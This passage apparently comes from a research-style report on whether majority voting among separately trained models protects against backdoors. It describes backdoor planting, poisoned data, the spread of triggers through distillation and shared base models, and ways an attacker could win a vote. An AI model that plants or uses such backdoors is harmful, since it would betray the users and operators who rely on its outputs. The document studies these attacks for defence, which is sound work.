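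*Apertus* (2025) describes how a Swiss team tried to give its models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a backdoor similar to Gaperon's. The models were meant to reply in German when a question ended with a nonsense string containing "chuela2502". The team used 50 invented conversations, each of which appeared twice in the training data. This is far less than was used for Gaperon, and less than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, so the backdoor may be weak. If it works, trying each family's German trigger on the other would directly test non-transferability, because the two backdoors have the same aim but different triggers.

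The Apertus team also published its poisoned examples so that others could reproduce the work. Anyone who later trains a model on public datasets without checking them could accidentally give it the same backdoor.

### Backdoors that firms inherit from the same base model

A user might instead hire three firms to each fine-tune a model for the same task, and all three might start from the same free base model. If that base model has a backdoor, each firm can pass it on even if its own data is clean.

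A backdoor planted for one task may not work properly after the model is fine-tuned for another, as with Gu and colleagues' sticker on Swedish signs. Newer attacks on base models avoid this problem by linking the trigger to a particular internal representation, the list of numbers that the model computes for a whole text, instead of to a label. When fine-tuning then teaches the model which representations belong to which labels, the trigger's representation gets a label too.

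In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks of this kind on BERT. They put six triggers into the base model and then fine-tuned it for nine text-classification tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the attack success rates were 45%, 90% and 91%, compared with 11% for a clean base model. The weakest attack succeeded 88% of the time when the task was to recognise offensive messages, but only 11% of the time on IMDb film reviews, where the rate for a clean base model was 9%.

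The table gives results for the strongest attack on five of the tasks. The last two columns show the effect of Zhao and colleagues' proposed remedy, applied either during fine-tuning or to the base model beforehand.

| Task | Clean base model | Backdoored base model | Remedy during fine-tuning | Remedy on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 8.0% | 99.6% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Offensive messages | 30.9% | 100% | 31.1% | 45.6% |
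| Spam in Enron's emails | 0.4% | 35.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 91.4% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 12.1% | 95.4% | 8.8% | 8.2% |

Accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. On the short film reviews, the fine-tuned model was 91.9% accurate on clean text, compared with 92.7% for a model built on a clean base model.

These experiments show one base model passing a backdoor to models for many tasks, which differs somewhat from several firms voting on one task. Because the attacker hasn't chosen a label, the firms' models might respond to the same trigger differently. If the task had two labels and each of three models associated the trigger with one at random, the wrong label would win the vote half the time. With six triggers, the attacker would have a 98% chance that at least one produced the desired majority, but would need to test them to find out which. Models that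 firms fine-tune from the same base model on the same data probably won't differ at random, and voting helps less the more alike the models are.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the words that activate the backdoor, so Patronus searches for those words. In a clean BERT model, adding one word to a text barely changes its representation. The similarity between the representations with and without the word averaged 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a backdoored model, adding a trigger reduced this similarity to 0.08, and the representations of different texts with the same trigger became almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. Patronus treats a word as a trigger if the first similarity is below 0.4 and the second is above 0.9.

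The defender then trains the model on texts that contain the suspicious words. The defender can do this during fine-tuning, with the correct labels, or beforehand, by training the model to represent each text the same way with and without the trigger. Cleaning the base model beforehand would protect all three firms at once, but in the table it worked less well for offensive messages.

The search found at least one trigger in all but one of 436 backdoored models and detected none in 15 clean ones. In a harder test that required finding every trigger, it found nearly all the single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of those that were longer words. Zhao and colleagues argue that finding most of them is enough, because the triggers lead to the same region of the model's internal space and closing off that region disables the rest. Nobody had planted about half of the words the search flagged,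 but these words had effects similar to the real triggers. This is further evidence that backdoors often respond to more than the attacker intended.

Patronus needs full access to the weights, so it can't check a model that is available only over the internet. Most of the tests were on BERT and similar models, which are much smaller than current language models. In a further test on GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the remedy reduced attack success on one task from 95.3% to 8.5%. It also worked when Zhao and colleagues redesigned an attack to make the triggers harder to distinguish. The remedy searches only for words, not writing styles, but Zhao and colleagues think a style trigger would change the text so much that simpler filters could catch it.

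### Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

Two firms with different base models may both use a third model as a teacher for distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, by De Muri, Vero and colleagues, studies the form of distillation in which the student is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the words the teacher picks. Each firm chooses its own questions, so it can make sure that both the questions and the teacher's answers look harmless.

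De Muri and colleagues tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 answer harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored model (the teacher) into a clean Llama 2 model (the student), using Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. Attack success rates ranged from 10.3% to 93.3% for the teachers and from 0.7% to 5.7% for the students. The success rate of the strongest backdoor, whose trigger was "SUDO", fell from 93.3% to 2.0%. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger did not make the student give harmful answers more often.

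The researchers' explanation is that the trigger words hardly ever appear in Alpaca, so the teacher's probabilities give the student almost no information about them. The same explanation would fit Heydari and colleagues' result, in which students trained on clean pictures picked up very little of the attackers' behaviour.

Backdoors passed from teacher to student much more readily when De Muri and colleagues used a trigger made of three words that were each common in the distillation data but rarely appeared together. One of these words alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly without changing its answer, and the student learns from many such shifts. To check this, they removed every instruction that contained any of the three words, then gradually restored the instructions. The student's backdoor became stronger as they restored more.

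The experiments tested two backdoors of this kind, one that made the model reply in French and one that made it answer harmful requests. The table shows how often the student models did each, with and without the trigger.

| Teacher and student | French, with trigger | French, without | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 49.7% | 1.7% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
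| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 62.8% | 1.9% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 68.6% | 3.3% | 20.7% | 21.1% |

The French backdoor passed from Meta's Llama 2 to a model from another company, Mistral, and worked on more than two-thirds of inputs. The backdoor for harmful answers did not usefully pass to the Mistral student model, which gave harmful answers to about a fifth of requests with or without the trigger. Distillation had therefore made the student less safe in general, which can't be seen from the attack success rate without the matching rate for inputs that lack the trigger.

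The Mistral result comes closer to a real exception than those in the previous sections on data and base weights. Nobody had tampered with the student, its base weights came from elsewhere, and the distillation questions were clean. But the student had learned directly from the backdoored model, and there is no reason to expect the trigger to work on a Mistral model that hadn't learned from it. Models in a vote may therefore share a teacher even if they have separate weights and makers.

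A backdoored teacher won't necessarily pass the backdoor to all its students, because they may learn from different data. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 3 model on three public datasets: Alpaca, ShareGPT (real conversations) and a set of programming tasks. When they chose the trigger for Alpaca alone, attack success was 23.9% for the Alpaca student and 7.8% and 8.9% for the others. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time without any trigger, so 7.8% and 8.9% are no clear sign of a backdoor. When they chose the trigger for all three datasets, attack success was 16.9%, 59.9% and 36.9%, in the same order.

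If three such students voted on whether to answer a harmful request, and their responses were independent, the attack would succeed about 4% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. The attacker therefore benefits from guessing which data the firms will use, which is easier when they use popular public datasets. The attack also requires the teacher's probabilities to be available. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute these probabilities, but a company that sells access to a model may show only the finished text.

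### One attacker who tampers with every model

An attacker who can plant a backdoor in every voting model doesn't need a trigger that transfers between models. Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020) demonstrated this early on in *Multi-Targeted Backdoor*, planting one trigger in several models with a different target label in each. In their example, four models classify the same picture as four different road signs: stop, turn left, turn right and make a U-turn. Their experiments used handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

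This violates the assumption that the trainers are separate. For instance, one contractor might have trained all the models, even though they carry different firms' names.

Using a different target label for each of four models is a poor way to win a vote. It could still prevent a majority, but the disagreement would alert the user. Suppose two models without the backdoor also vote, and both recognise the sign correctly. If the four wrong answers are all different, the correct one wins a plurality with two votes against one for each of the others. If the attacker had given all four models the same target label, the wrong answer would win by four votes to two.

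### Adversarial examples against a vote

Even if a user chooses three honest trainers with separate data, base models and teachers, an adversarial example can still make the majority vote wrong, because one altered picture can cause errors in several honestly trained models.

*Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network* describes an earlier counterpart to Kwon and colleagues' backdoor that plants nothing in the models. The attack alters one picture so that several models give different wrong answers, each chosen in advance, and the paper reports a 100% attack success rate on handwritten digits. The method adjusts the picture using the same models it then attacks, so the 100% isn't a transfer rate, which is the share of altered pictures that also fool a model the attacker did not use to make them.

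Suppose that an altered stop sign makes any given honest model answer "speed limit" with probability t. If the models' errors are independent, the attacker wins a vote among three with probability

3t² − 2t³.

If a picture has a t = 30% chance of fooling each model independently, it fools a majority of three models 21.6% of the time and a majority of five 16.3% of the time. The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because shared features are what make adversarial examples transfer. If every picture fooled either all of the models or none of them, the attacker would win 30% of the time however many models voted. A picture that fools the models in different ways is less useful to the attacker, because the wrong votes would be split between labels such as "speed limit" and "warning".

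An attacker can also combine the two methods. Suppose that one of the three models has the yellow-sticker backdoor and the other two are honest. The sticker secures the first vote, so the attacker needs to fool only one honest model, and can alter the rest of the picture to do it. If the sticker and the alterations don't interfere with each other, the attacker wins with probability

1 − (1 − t)²

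when the honest models' errors are independent. For t = 30% this is 51%, more than twice the chance of winning with the alterations alone. If a picture always fools both honest models or neither, it is 30%. The same sticker without the alterations would have lost the vote by two to one.

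## How independent model trainers are in practice

Hundreds of language models have answered the same public test questions, so researchers can measure how often models from different firms make the same mistake. A vote among models corrects fewer errors the more often they make the same mistake.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two leaderboards, one run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). Averaged across pairs of models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with 13% and 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Part of the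 excess over chance may come from the questions themselves, because a tempting wrong option can attract models of any origin.

On Hugging Face, wrong answers matched 6.6 percentage points more often when the models came from the same company, and 7.6 points more often when they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining mistakes, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. In one pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 (made by the company Writer) gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

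Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and c_exp is the expected rate for two independent models of the same accuracy whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options and 90% accuracy, c_exp is 81.3%, so two models that agree on 88% of questions have a κ of about 0.36. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. κ rose with accuracy, so the most accurate models, which a user would most want in a vote, tend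 to make the most similar mistakes.

Correlated errors can make a vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that n models whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent models. For the paper's nine models, φ was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

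Voting cannot choose the right answer if every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2% of the problems, so a user who checks models two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together.

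Two models from different families can accept the same false statements about as often as two from the same family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading their verdicts from their internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both accepted was 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With another way of reading the activations, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%.

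Their formula explains why the effect is small. If each of two models accepts a false statement with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each have a 20% error rate, the chance that both are wrong is 9.8% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Halving the error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers that chance to 4.2%, so accuracy matters more than model family here.

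A user can also select models by how differently they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compressed pairs of replies from 38 models to measure how much structure they shared. Groups of five models chosen because their replies shared little structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

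Most of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer. Researchers disagree about how similar models are in open-ended writing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the reported similarity arises because the models answered the same prompt, though some remains after accounting for that.

### Why shared mistakes are not evidence of shared backdoors

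None of these results is evidence that the models share a backdoor. The test questions presumably contain no triggers, so a backdoor would not have activated, and models without backdoors also make matching mistakes.

How similarly two models answer ordinary questions is a poor guide to whether they share a backdoor. If someone fine-tunes a backdoor into a copy of a model, the copy and the original may make nearly all the same mistakes, even though only the copy has the backdoor. Two models fine-tuned on the same poisoned data can share a backdoor even if they make different mistakes on ordinary questions.

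Shared mistakes weaken a majority vote because they can supply the extra votes an attacker needs. Suppose one of five models has a backdoor and each of the other four gives the attacker's answer by mistake 5% of the time. The attacker needs at least two of those four for a majority, and gets them 1.4% of the time if the models' mistakes are independent and 5% of the time if they always coincide.

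### What trainers have in common

Shared training data is a more direct reason to worry about shared backdoors. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, which is a free archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month. An investigation by *The Atlantic*, described in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, listed Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the archive's other users.

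A user can't tell from the public summaries of training data how much two firms' data overlap. AIAL, a research group that reviewed the summaries, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers mention Common Crawl without saying which version they used.

Firms normally filter the Common Crawl archive, and different filters keep different pages. Common Crawl lists filtered collections by Google, Meta, Hugging Face and others. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish in both FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which two teams had built separately. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, found that 58% of the Tamil text in Google's C4 also appeared in identical or nearly identical form in another collection, CulturaX, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appeared in C4.

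If poisoned pages passed the filters at the same rate as this Tamil text, and C4 contained 430 of them, about 250 would also be in CulturaX, which is the number Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. That rate is a guess, because poison may look unlike ordinary text and the filters may remove it.

Firms also train models on text that models have written. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models" to produce training data for GPT-6 Astra. De Muri and colleagues relied on the teacher model's probabilities to pass backdoors to the student, so their results don't show how easily a backdoor would spread through text alone.

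Shared base weights are a more certain way for a backdoor to reach several models, but they don't affect every trainer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. A user who hires three small firms has more reason to ask which base model each one started from. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, since vendors may use overlapping data and the same base models and test suites.

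Firms can also share training software. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* planted its backdoors by altering the code that calculates the loss during training, without changing the stored data or the finished weights. If an attacker put such code into a widely used library, honest trainers who installed it could all produce models with the same backdoor.

Some training data is not available to every model trainer. OpenAI also used pages from its own crawler, conversations with its users, and private data from partners and vendors. Poisoned conversations might affect only OpenAI's models, but a vendor that sells data to several laboratories could poison all of their models.

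### The experiment with 27 independently written programs

Engineers hoped to use voting against programming mistakes long before anyone proposed it against backdoors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

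Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on another million random tests. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

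Some of the students made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs.

Majority voting would still have removed roughly 95% of failures. The average program failed on 702 of the million tests. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that in an average group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37 tests. That is over thirty times as many as if the programs had failed independently, when the number would have been about one.

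Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies. Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, not far above the 131 for voting. On this task, at least, the AI agents' mistakes overlapped more than the students' had.

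*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five solutions gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

These experiments are a good parallel for honest models' mistakes but a poorer one for backdoor triggers. The students' failures coincided because they all attempted the same difficult geometry. Recognising road signs gives two attackers no reason to both choose a yellow square as their trigger, so backdoors could coincide much less often than mistakes do. When backdoors do coincide, the likely causes are copied triggers and shared data or weights, which have little to do with how hard the task is.

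Random testing also can't measure the risk from triggers as it measured the programs' mistakes. If a trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a million random three-token strings have less than a one in 100 million chance of including it. Even for ordinary faults, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. An attacker increases the risk, because if they know a rare input on which several models fail, they can use it every time.

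### Who can afford a vote, and who uses one

The cost depends mainly on whether the user pays for complete training, fine-tuning or only queries. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. If a graphics processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens costs about $35,000. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model at this scale. Three trainers would cost about $105,000 before their fees, which a company or public agency could afford for an important system.

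It could not buy three of the strongest models this way. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times as much, and the model is probably far larger too. Few organisations could pay for even one such run.

Fine-tuning is much cheaper. On the same assumptions, training the 13-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes about half an hour of processor time and costs less than $2. Almost any business could afford three such jobs, but they would be independent only if the three base models had separate origins.

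Anyone who already pays for one model can probably afford to query three. Chen's reported experiments included all 67 models and cost about $270 in queries. For a heavy user, though, querying three similarly priced models triples the bill, and the user cannot influence how any of them was trained.

Many companies already have access to several providers. Chen describes firms that choose among hundreds of models by cost, speed, reliability and ability. Sending each query only to the model that suits it best gives no protection if that model has a backdoor, because no other models vote on the answer. Gorbett and colleagues note that using one language model to check another is also common, mainly to grade answers, filter training data and monitor models in use.

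Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that compared programs in live use to guard against programming mistakes. The Airbus A310 airliner had two programs for controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Each system had a safe way to stop, so it didn't have to work out which program was right.

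Knight and Leveson expected the expense to limit projects to duplicating only their most critical functions. A user of AI agents could do the same by consulting two more models only before an agent transfers money or deletes files. If one action in fifty is that serious, this adds 4% to the number of queries. This approach would miss a backdoor that does its damage through a series of routine-looking steps.
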